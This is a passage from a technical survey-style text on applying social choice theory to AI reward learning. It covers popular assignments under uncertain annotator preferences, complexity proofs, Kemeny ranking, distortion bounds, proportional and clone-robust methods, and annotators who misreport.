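Suppose there are two prompts and two responses, A and B, and each response can be used only once. Three annotators have the following preferences.

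| Annotator | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Votes for A then B | Votes for B then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | A | B | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | B | A | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | | 4 | 2 |

Giving A to prompt 1 and B to prompt 2 is sum-popular, because it wins four votes to two. But it loses two votes to none in annotator 3's profile, so it is not certainly popular. The opposite assignment loses in the other two profiles, so no assignment is certainly popular. The result would be the same if 999 annotators agreed and one disagreed.

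Without capacity limits, a policy would be certainly popular only if it gave every annotator her favourite response at every prompt. Independent uncertainty would be at least as strict, because it also includes profiles that combine one annotator's ranking for prompt 1 with another's for prompt 2. Of the four models, only summed votes represent majority rule among annotators.

The other models are useful if annotators are the voters within each profile and the variation has another source. Several profiles could represent panels in different countries. Bounded swaps could represent annotators who sometimes put two similar responses in the wrong order, and independent uncertainty could represent annotators who have not compared every pair. A certainly popular response is then one that no majority would replace in any country, or under any way of filling in the missing answers.

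Such a response may not exist. In the earlier example with three language models, model 1 is unbeaten among English-speaking users, but the majority preferences of Spanish-speaking users form a cycle, so no model is popular in both groups.

### One prompt and a list of responses

With a single prompt and a list of candidate responses, all four models are easy. Suppose each annotator $i$ has a set $P_i$ of possible rankings, and any combination of rankings may occur. To test response $y$ against a rival $y'$, a developer needs the worst total vote over all combinations. Since each annotator's ranking varies separately, this is the sum of the annotators' worst votes:

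$$\min_{\text{all combinations}}\ \sum_i \text{vote}_i(y,y')\;=\;\sum_i\ \min_{\succ\,\in P_i}\text{vote}_i^{\succ}(y,y').$$

Response $y$ is certainly popular if this sum is at least zero for every rival. The worst combination may differ from one rival to the next without affecting the test, because $y$ is compared with each rival separately. With four responses and a hundred annotators, testing every response requires 1,200 worst-case votes, even if the number of possible profiles is enormous.

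| Kind of variation | What to count when testing $y$ against $y'$ |
|---|---|
| Independent uncertainty | An annotator votes against $y$ if any of her possible rankings puts $y'$ higher |
| Several profiles | The margin in each listed profile, of which the lowest decides |
| Up to $k$ swaps per annotator | An annotator votes against $y$ unless she ranks it more than $k$ places above $y'$ |
| Summed votes | The margins of all profiles added together |

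For example, suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank $y$ above $y'$, but 15 of them place it only one position higher. If every annotator may have swapped one neighbouring pair, $y$ could lose by 45 votes to 55, so it is not certainly popular.

Csáji also takes the worst case separately for each agent when working with matchings. In a two-sided market, this makes it quick to check one proposed matching, but there are exponentially many matchings to choose from. A developer with a list of responses can check them all. This also works for many prompts if the response to each can be chosen independently, because the vote then separates by prompt.

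No published result appears to settle the case where a company assigns prompts to model variants with limited capacity, sums the annotators' votes, and is unsure of some of their rankings. Checking one assignment is still fast, because a standard matching algorithm can find the rival that does best against it in the worst case. But the algorithm that searches for a sum-popular assignment requires the margin between two options to reverse its sign when they swap places, and worst-case margins do not. For example, if a prompt has only one annotator and her preference between two variants is unknown, the worst-case margin is −1 for either variant against the other.

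### The chance that a response is unbeaten

Requiring certainty may be too strict, so a developer might prefer the response most likely to be unbeaten. The probabilities could come from a model that predicts how each person would rank the candidates, as Conitzer and colleagues propose.

Using each annotator's most likely ranking can pick the less likely majority winner. Suppose two annotators each prefer A to B with probability 55%, independently, and a third certainly prefers B. A wins by two votes to one if we count their most likely preferences. But A actually wins only if both uncertain annotators prefer it, which happens about 30% of the time, so B wins about 70% of the time.

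For a short list, one can compute the exact probability by adding annotators one at a time and tracking the probability of each combination of running margins. With 100 annotators and four responses, one response has at most about a million combinations of margins against its three rivals. With 20 responses, the bound is about $10^{38}$.

No method is likely to avoid this growth completely, because computing the probability exactly is hard when the list is long. The classic problem that shows why is counting the on/off settings of some switches in which every pair on a given list of pairs has at least one switch on. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that this problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

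The counting problem becomes a question about annotators if each switch is an annotator with two equally likely rankings, "on" and "off", and each pair is a rival to response $y$. The two annotators in a pair rank that rival below $y$ when on and above $y$ when off. All other annotators have a fixed opinion of that rival and split evenly, with one extra annotator added if their number is odd. Then $y$ loses to the rival exactly when both switches are off. The probability that $y$ is unbeaten is therefore the number of settings that satisfy every pair, divided by the total number of settings. Anyone who could compute this probability quickly could also solve the counting problem quickly.

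Deciding whether $y$ has any chance at all can also be hard. The same construction expresses 3-satisfiability if each rival represents three switches instead of two and some switches help when they are off. But the question is easy if the uncertainty comes only from missing comparisons, because placing $y$ as high in each annotator's ranking as her recorded answers allow gives $y$ its best result against every rival at once.

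A developer can estimate the probability by simulation even when exact calculation is impractical. About 18,400 simulated panels are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many responses there are. The estimate is reliable only if the probabilities assigned to the rankings are right.

The complexity of the corresponding problem for matchings is less clear. Csáji leaves to future work the problem of finding the matching most likely to be popular. More is known about the chance that a matching is stable. Aziz, Biró and colleagues studied two-sided markets in which each agent's ranking is random in *Stable Matching with Uncertain Linear Preferences* (2016). In their example with two men and two women, the only matching that is stable under everyone's most likely preferences has a 48% chance of being stable, while the other matching has a 52% chance.

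They illustrate the difference between independent and joint uncertainty with an example of interns and project leaders who may change their minds after three months. If each project leader learns different things, the changes may be independent. But if an intern performs well, all the leaders are likely to rank that intern higher, so a model needs probabilities for whole preference profiles. Annotators could show the same pattern if many misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

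| Question about stability | Independent rankings | Listed profiles with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a given matching to be stable? | #P-complete | Polynomial |
| Is a given matching certainly stable? | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Does a certainly stable matching exist? | Polynomial | NP-complete |

The problem in the first row, computing the probability that a given matching is stable, is #P-complete even when each agent has only two possible rankings. It can be solved in polynomial time if the preferences of everyone on one side are known with certainty. If the input lists the possible preference profiles with their probabilities, adding the probabilities of the profiles in which the matching is stable gives the answer.

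The last row reverses the order of difficulty. Under independent uncertainty, a pair can upset a matching in some profile exactly when each of the two might prefer the other, so Aziz and colleagues can replace all the possible profiles with one partial ranking per agent. With listed profiles, the two preferences may never occur in the same profile, so this replacement fails. The dominant matchings in the earlier table follow the same pattern because Csáji solves their independent case by converting it into a question about stable matchings.

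Stability has no counterpart for responses to a prompt, because a prompt and a response cannot leave their assigned partners for each other. The results do suggest that developers should record which annotators' errors are likely to occur together.

### When hardness carries over

A hardness proof for matchings applies to reward learning only if one can rewrite every hard case as prompts, responses and annotators' rankings, in polynomial time and with the same answer. Rewriting in the other direction, by turning an assignment of prompts into a matching problem, lets a developer use an existing matching algorithm, but it does not show that the original task is as hard as matching in general.

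The hardness results for two-sided markets do not meet this requirement as they stand, because responses do not vote. In the proof with two profiles, moving $p$ from $z$ to $q$ wins because $p$ and $q$, on opposite sides of the market, vote for it and only $z$ votes against. If only one side votes, the market is one-sided, and all four problems have polynomial-time algorithms. So unless P = NP, removing one side's votes must change the answer in some cases.

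A developer could create the missing votes by counting annotators' rankings of both sides of a matching. Suppose a system has to place one exercise in each lesson of a course. Two teachers each rank the exercises for each lesson and the lessons for each exercise, and they may rule out unsuitable pairs. If the developer adds up all these rankings, the teachers' rankings of lessons count as the exercises' votes. Any two-sided market with two preference profiles can be written as such a task, so finding a popular placement is NP-hard. The problem would be polynomial again if the developer counted only the rankings of exercises for each lesson.

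The earlier result on single votes for whole policies carries over to reward learning because its voters and issues correspond to annotators and prompts. Three other tasks also have hard cases: choosing a matching among the people who vote on it, ranking every response, and finding the linear reward that makes the fewest errors.

### Responses that are matchings

Some prompts ask for a matching. For example, a school might ask a language model to pair older pupils with younger ones and then let the pupils vote on the proposals. Each possible response is a matching, each voter is one of the people in it, and a popular response is exactly a popular matching, so the literature on popular matchings applies directly.

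The difficulty depends on what the pupils' preferences look like:

- If they form two groups and nobody is indifferent, any stable matching will do.
- If ties are allowed, Csáji attributes the proof of NP-hardness to work by Ágnes Cseh and colleagues.
- If any two pupils may be paired, as when people choose roommates, Faenza and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a single profile.
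- If there are two complete profiles for two groups, the problem is NP-hard even when only four pupils' preferences differ between them. Bullinger, Gangam and Shahkar proved this and gave a fast algorithm for profiles that differ in one person's preferences.

Comparing only a few candidate matchings avoids the computational hardness. If the model writes four proposals, the pupils can vote on all six pairs, and the test for an unbeaten response is the same as for any other text. But a proposal that passes is popular only relative to the other three. The hardness results become relevant when the response must be unbeaten by every matching the model could have proposed.

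Csáji proves that checking whether a proposed matching is popular takes polynomial time in all four two-sided models, even though finding one is NP-complete. A developer who knows everyone's preferences could therefore reward an AI model for a matching that passes the check, without first finding one. The AI model would have to do the search, and no known efficient method succeeds in every case.

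### Ranking all the responses

A popular response goes first in the ranking, but a reward model also has to order the others. One natural choice is Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements, where a disagreement is a pair of responses that an annotator ranks the other way round.

In the earlier example with 23 voters, the ranking B, C, A disagrees with 12 voters about A and B, 10 about B and C, and 8 about A and C. Its total of 30 is the lowest of any ranking. C, A, B totals 32, and A, B, C totals 36.

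If no other response beats a given response by majority, that response can come first in a Kemeny ranking. Moving it to the top changes its order only relative to the responses that were above it, and none of them beats it by majority, so the move cannot increase the number of disagreements. Finding such a response is as easy as testing for popularity. The hard part is ordering the responses below it or choosing among responses that form a cycle.

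Kemeny's rule is NP-hard because of a problem that Richard Karp listed in 1972. Given some points and arrows between them, it asks for an order in which as few arrows as possible point backwards. To express it as a vote, let each point be a response. For every arrow from $y$ to $y'$, add two annotators:

1. One ranks $y$ first and $y'$ second, followed by the other responses in some order.
2. One ranks the other responses in the reverse order, followed by $y$ and then $y'$.

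The two annotators agree that $y$ is better than $y'$ and disagree about every other pair. Every ranking therefore disagrees with them the same number of times, plus two more if it puts $y'$ above $y$, so the Kemeny ranking is the order with the fewest backward arrows. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and Dwork and colleagues later showed that it is hard even with four annotators.

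This proof works only if annotators can produce any pattern of majorities among responses. Brandt and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of majority patterns can arise when agents vote on assignments of houses, and that almost every pattern that does arise comes from a single preference profile. A hardness proof for ordinary voting therefore does not automatically apply to assignments, even though assignments are a special case of voting.

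Kemeny's rule is easy to compute for the short lists that annotators usually rank. Four responses have 24 possible rankings. For 20 responses, a computer can build the best order of each subset from those of smaller subsets, which requires about a million subsets instead of $2.4\times10^{18}$ rankings. Longer lists need approximations, such as sorting responses by their number of defeats.

### The linear reward with the fewest errors

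Often no linear reward can reproduce every majority preference, so a developer might look for the linear reward that gets the fewest comparisons wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues write this task as an integer program and state that it "cannot be efficiently solved". They do not prove this, but it can be proved using Karp's problem.

Suppose there are three prompts, each with two responses. Each response has one of three styles, and the reward has one weight for each style.

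| Prompt | Majority's choice | Other response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal | Funny |
| 2 | Funny | Brief |
| 3 | Brief | Formal |

Every prompt has a Condorcet winner, and no prompt has a cycle among its responses. But to choose every winner, the reward would need to weight formal above funny, funny above brief, and brief above formal. This is impossible, so at least one choice must be wrong.

With more styles, each arrow in Karp's problem becomes a separate prompt. An arrow from style $u$ to style $v$ means that the majority prefers a response in style $u$ to one in style $v$. A linear reward gets this comparison right exactly when it gives $u$ the higher weight, so the reward with the fewest errors also gives the order with the fewest backward arrows. Minimising errors is therefore NP-hard even with two responses per prompt and no majority cycles at any prompt. Johnson and Preparata proved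 in 1978 that a geometric version of the problem, finding the half of a sphere that contains the most points, is also NP-hard.

The same construction shows that finding a popular policy can be NP-hard when prompts share reward parameters, even if one always exists. Suppose every prompt has two responses, and the number of annotators and the majority margin are the same across prompts. One policy then beats another under summed votes exactly when it gives the majority's choice at more prompts. A policy with the fewest errors among those the reward can produce is therefore popular, because none of the others can beat it, but finding such a policy is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can extend the result for capacity limits to shared reward parameters in general.

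Deciding whether any linear reward gets everything right is much easier, since a linear program can do it. Nasipuri and colleagues also describe what a proof of failure looks like. For each comparison, subtract the losing response's features from the winning response's features. No linear reward gets every comparison right exactly when some combination of these differences, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. In the example with three styles, the plain sum is enough:

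$$(\text{formal}-\text{funny})+(\text{funny}-\text{brief})+(\text{brief}-\text{formal})=0.$$

A reward that got all three right would give each difference a positive score, but the scores must add up to zero.

Nasipuri and colleagues prove that such a conflict cannot arise if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features, the features have no special alignment, and the developer has already removed any majority cycles. Minimising errors also takes only polynomial time if the number of features is small and fixed, because the brute-force method described earlier then works. Hard cases arise only when there are many features and even more responses, which is usual for a reward model.

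In practice, developers instead minimise a penalty that is easier to minimise, such as the Bradley–Terry loss or the one in the linear program with slack. Nasipuri and colleagues find that their penalty, given enough weight, cuts the errors in their one-feature example from four to two, the fewest possible with a linear reward. NP-hardness means that no known efficient method can guarantee the fewest errors every time, but it does not rule out good results on ordinary data.

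The problem may be even harder when prompts have three or more responses. Shared parameters can create a cycle among policies, so a popular policy may not exist. Checking whether a proposed policy is popular means comparing it with every other policy the reward can produce. Nobody appears to have determined the exact complexity of deciding whether a popular policy exists in this case. The proof for linear rewards also does not settle the complexity for neural networks whose features change during training.

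## Judging the result: minorities, strength of preference, duplicates and manipulation

Even when a developer can find an unbeaten response quickly, someone still has to decide whether to train a model to give it. A majority may prefer the response only slightly while a minority strongly dislikes it, or the same minority may lose on every prompt. Duplicate responses and dishonest annotators can also change which response training favours. A reviewer can check for each of these problems before approving a reward model, although people may disagree about what to do when the reviewer finds one.

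### Strength of preference

A response can win a majority vote and still have a much lower average value than the loser. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, 10% of annotators value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 90% value A at 0 and B at 0.001. B wins by 90 to 10, but A's average value is 0.1, about 111 times as high as B's average of 0.0009.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large this loss can get. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy that the method learns. They give each annotator $i$ a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that she chooses between responses by her own Bradley–Terry formula:

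$$P_i(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))\big).$$

The sharpness $\eta$ determines how reliably annotators pick the response they prefer. Because annotators who are almost indifferent choose almost at random, the labels contain some information about strength of preference. In the example above, with $\eta=10$, A wins about 55% of the labels even though 90% of annotators prefer B. If the majority valued B at 0.03 instead, B would win about 52% of the labels, although A's average utility would still be 3.7 times B's.

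Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of maximal lotteries is

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Their argument also gives this bound for any popular response, if we count votes by these noisy labels. It replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line bound. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\Big(\frac{u}{4}-\ell v\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}.$$

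Averaging over annotators turns $u$ and $v$ into the average utilities of two responses. A popular response wins at least half the labels against the response with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero. The popular response's average utility is therefore at least $4\ell = 1/D(\eta)$ times the highest average utility.

Standard training follows the Borda count when it can set each score freely. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$. They also show that, when $\eta$ is large, its distortion is at least about $\eta$, roughly twice that of maximal lotteries.

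| Sharpness $\eta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

No rule can guarantee less distortion than maximal lotteries if each annotator labels only one pair and there are many responses. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a small minority that values one special response at 1 and a majority that slightly values all the others. They balance the groups so that the labels split evenly on every pair of responses. No rule can then identify the special response from the labels, even with unlimited data.

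When the policy has to stay close to the original model, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially in $\eta$, while the bound for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not change. Suppose $\eta=10$ and there are three responses, A, B and C. One annotator in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. A and B both lose almost every comparison with C, but B loses slightly less often because a few annotators strongly prefer it. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, B therefore gets a higher reward than A. If the original model also almost never gives C, the policy cannot move far enough to make C common, so training favours B over A, even though A's average utility is about 500 times higher. Annotators who compared A and B directly would choose A 73% of the time. A reviewer should therefore check that the data include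 enough direct comparisons between responses the model is likely to give.

None of these bounds protects a particular minority. Suppose 51% of users value X at 1 and Y at 0, and the other 49% the reverse. Always giving X produces an average utility of 0.51, the most any policy can achieve without knowing who the user is. Its distortion is therefore 1, the best possible, yet 49% of users get nothing they value. The common scale also limits how much anyone's preference can count, so a person whose safety is at stake may count no more than one who cares strongly about tone.

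A reviewer can look for weak majorities by asking a sample of annotators to rate how much better their preferred response is. If another response has a much higher average rating than the popular one, the prompt is worth reviewing more closely. People use rating scales differently and may exaggerate, so a higher average alone is not a reason to overrule the vote. Halpern and colleagues note that the time an annotator takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

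### A minority that loses every time

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses, X and Y, for each of 1,000 prompts, and X wins 51 to 49 on every prompt. The popular policy always gives X. If the same 51 people form the majority each time, they always get the response they prefer and the other 49 never do. If people's opinions on different prompts are unrelated, each annotator gets her preferred response on about 510 prompts. The majority margins are the same in both cases.

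To distinguish these cases, a reviewer needs to know which labels came from the same person. The reviewer can then calculate, for each annotator, the share of prompts on which the policy gives the response she prefers. A cluster of annotators with very low shares would reveal a permanent minority.

If the model is given information about its user, it can serve such a minority separately. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy whose response probabilities depend on which groups the user belongs to. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. With enough data, the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues then holds within every group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared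 with 1.28 for NLHF.

The number of labels this method needs is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, and the method guarantees nothing to a minority that nobody has named. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

### Giving each view a share of the replies

A policy can also divide its replies among different views without knowing who the user is. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because standard training and NLHF can both produce a policy that always gives the response a narrow majority prefers.

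They set four conditions for a policy. Two are standard: moving a response up in someone's ranking must not lower its probability, and a response everyone prefers to another must be at least as likely as that other response. The other two are new. Let $w(y)$ be the share of annotators who rank $y$ first.

- **Proportional representation:** the policy gives $y$ a probability of at least $\alpha\,w(y)$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number no greater than 1 that may depend on the population.
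- **Bounded robustness:** if only the annotators who rank $y$ first misreport their preferences, the probability of $y$ is at most $\gamma_1 w(y)+\gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and $\gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$.

The Borda rule and maximal lotteries violate both new conditions. In the 51–49 example, both rules choose X with certainty, although only part of the population supports it, so Y gets no probability. The published version of the paper, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, renames the conditions population-proportional alignment and population-bounded manipulability.

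Picking one annotator at random and returning her favourite response would satisfy all four conditions, but pairwise vote shares do not determine how many annotators rank each response first. For example, if half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair ties and nobody puts B first. Every pair also ties if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then B is the favourite of half the annotators.

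Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the votes. Everyone who ranks $y$ first votes for it against every rival, so $w(y)$ cannot exceed the lowest vote share $y$ gets against any rival. In the earlier example with ten annotators and a cycle, these limits are 40% for A, 40% for B and 30% for C. A policy with probabilities in the same proportions gives A and B 36% each and C 27%. Since the limits add up to 110%, every response gets at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of its true first-choice share. This guarantee weakens on long lists. If 100 responses all tie, the limits are 50% each and add up to 5,000%, so a response might get only 2% of its true share.

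Kim and colleagues' method also has a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares towards always giving the Condorcet winner. They report that it was effective in tests on recommendation tasks and language model training.

### Offering several responses

A model can serve different views at once by showing a user several responses. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves that $k$ responses can meet the target described earlier, winning at least $k/(k+1)$ of comparisons with any single response, and that no method can guarantee a higher share.

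The proof uses a game in which $k+1$ players each draw one response. A player wins if a random user strictly prefers her response to all the others. If all the players use the same policy, each wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another response. So no rival response can beat all $k$ draws from the equilibrium policy more than $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

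In the 51–49 example with two responses, the equilibrium policy gives X with probability 50.5%. After two independent draws, a user from either group has about a 75% chance of seeing the response she prefers. Showing X and Y together would be better here, but that requires knowing the important alternatives in advance. The equilibrium policy avoids this requirement because it can be an ordinary language model that the developer samples twice.

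The guarantee does not protect small minorities. When a policy shows $k$ responses, a response must sometimes appear if more than $1/(k+1)$ of users rank it first, so a policy that shows two may never show the favourite of a third of users. Protecting every group larger than 10% takes nine responses. Training is also harder, because there is no general proof that self-play reaches the equilibrium when $k$ is greater than 1. If a product later shows only one response, a policy built for two is guaranteed to win only a third of comparisons.

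### The case for majority rule

Supporters of majority rule can reply that proportional policies often give people responses they do not want. If 90% of users prefer X and the rest prefer Y, always giving X satisfies 90% of them, while giving X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time satisfies only 82% on average, because the policy cannot direct Y to the users who want it. The mixed policy would also lose a vote to always giving X by 46 to 54. When a model can give only one response, no policy has a better guaranteed win rate than a maximal lottery.

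This loss in satisfied users almost disappears in close votes. With a 51–49 split, proportional replies satisfy 50.02% of users instead of 51%. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when the groups are nearly equal and the same people would otherwise lose repeatedly. Sharing is hardest to justify when the minority's response is false or dangerous, because a tenth of annotators believing a false answer is not a good reason to give it one time in ten.

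### Near-duplicates

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and every extra version counts in the Borda scores that Bradley–Terry training follows.

In the earlier example where three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, the fitted reward puts B ahead of the Condorcet winner, A. If the set also includes three near-copies of A, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of it, then four responses beat B instead of one, and A overtakes B in the fitted reward even though no annotator has changed their mind.

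Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that adding a near-copy should barely change the existing rewards, and that the copy and the original should get nearly equal rewards. They prove that standard training fails this test, and they correct it by weighting the loss:

$$L_w(r)=-\sum_{y\ne y'}w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

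The weight $w(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is the candidate nearest to a random point in the space of possible responses. Near-copies lie close together, so they split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighting makes the reward stable, provided that similar responses also get similar vote shares.

In the example, if A, B and C each had a weight of one third, the four versions of A would share that third and B would stay first. The weighted loss therefore undoes the effect of the copies, but it does not make the reward follow the majority.

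Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on answers to a single prompt, using language models to write and annotate the answers. Adding near-copies changed the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one. However, the weights depend on how the developer measures similarity between texts. A strange answer far from all the others may also get a large weight because it is the nearest answer to a large empty region around it.

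The majority test is less sensitive to duplicates because it considers each pair separately, so extra copies of a losing response do not affect whether another response is unbeaten. Maximal lotteries are robust to exact copies but not to near-copies, because a tiny difference between two versions can reverse a close vote. Suppose B beats A by 50.1% to 49.9%, while a reworded version of A beats B by the same margin and also beats A. Adding the reworded version switches the lottery from always choosing B to always choosing the reworded version. If A had already been beating B, the lottery would only have switched from one wording of A to another.

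A reviewer can test for this by adding a few paraphrases of the leading responses, collecting votes on them and repeating the calculation. If only the wording of the top response changes, that is harmless, but if its substance changes, the result depends on which versions happened to be in the sample.

### Annotators who misreport

Annotators who know how a developer will combine their answers may try to influence the result. In the same five-person example, B has a Borda score of 0.7 and A has 0.6. If two of A's three supporters falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's score falls to 0.5 and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits *Distributional Preference Learning* with showing that RLHF can create this incentive.

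Annotators who can report degrees of preference may also gain by exaggerating. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example with two responses. One annotator gives response A a probability of 60%, and all the others give it 20%. The aggregation rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each response, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A gets 33% if everyone is honest, but the first annotator can raise that to 60%, her true preference, by claiming 87%.

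Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the harm their reports do to others. Each annotator's charge is the distance between the combined answer and the other annotators' reports, minus the smallest distance that would have been possible without her report. Honesty is then each annotator's best strategy, whatever the others do. The scheme assumes that annotators weigh money against influence in a known way, and a developer would have to charge people it normally pays.

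One dishonest annotator can greatly worsen the result when a method maximises average utility. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and the method then chooses a policy that suits her but is almost worthless on average.

Majority voting limits what an annotator can achieve by lying. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and an annotator prefers B. She already votes for B against A, so no change to her answers can make B beat A. But she can create a cycle. For example, suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. A beats both rivals by two votes to one. If the second annotator instead reports B, C, A, then C beats A, and the three majorities form a cycle. The maximal lottery then picks each response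 with probability one third. The second annotator gains if she prefers B to A by more than she prefers A to C.

Cycles cannot form when each prompt has only two responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody can gain by lying in this case if the developer holds a separate vote on each prompt and counts only which response each person prefers. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Its main theorem also implies that a single linear model can match the average effect of these votes on every person's welfare as closely as desired, though it may answer some prompts differently.

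Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with more than two alternatives, a method that never rewards lying can have average utility as low as $1/k$ of the best possible, where $k$ is the number of annotators. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed responses. The first kind may choose responses that are bad for everyone else, and the second can't choose a third response even if everyone prefers it.

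One proposed compromise estimates each annotator's feature weights separately and uses the median weight for each feature. An annotator whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating further. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs, but this guarantee holds only if the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others.

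Careless answers can change a close vote just as strategic ones can. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A reviewer can recount each vote without such annotators and report how many people would have to change their answers to reverse the result. With 100 annotators, reversing a 51–49 vote takes two people and reversing a 60–40 vote takes eleven. Removing inconsistent annotators may also exclude people with sincere but unusual views, so the reviewer should check who was removed before accepting the new result.
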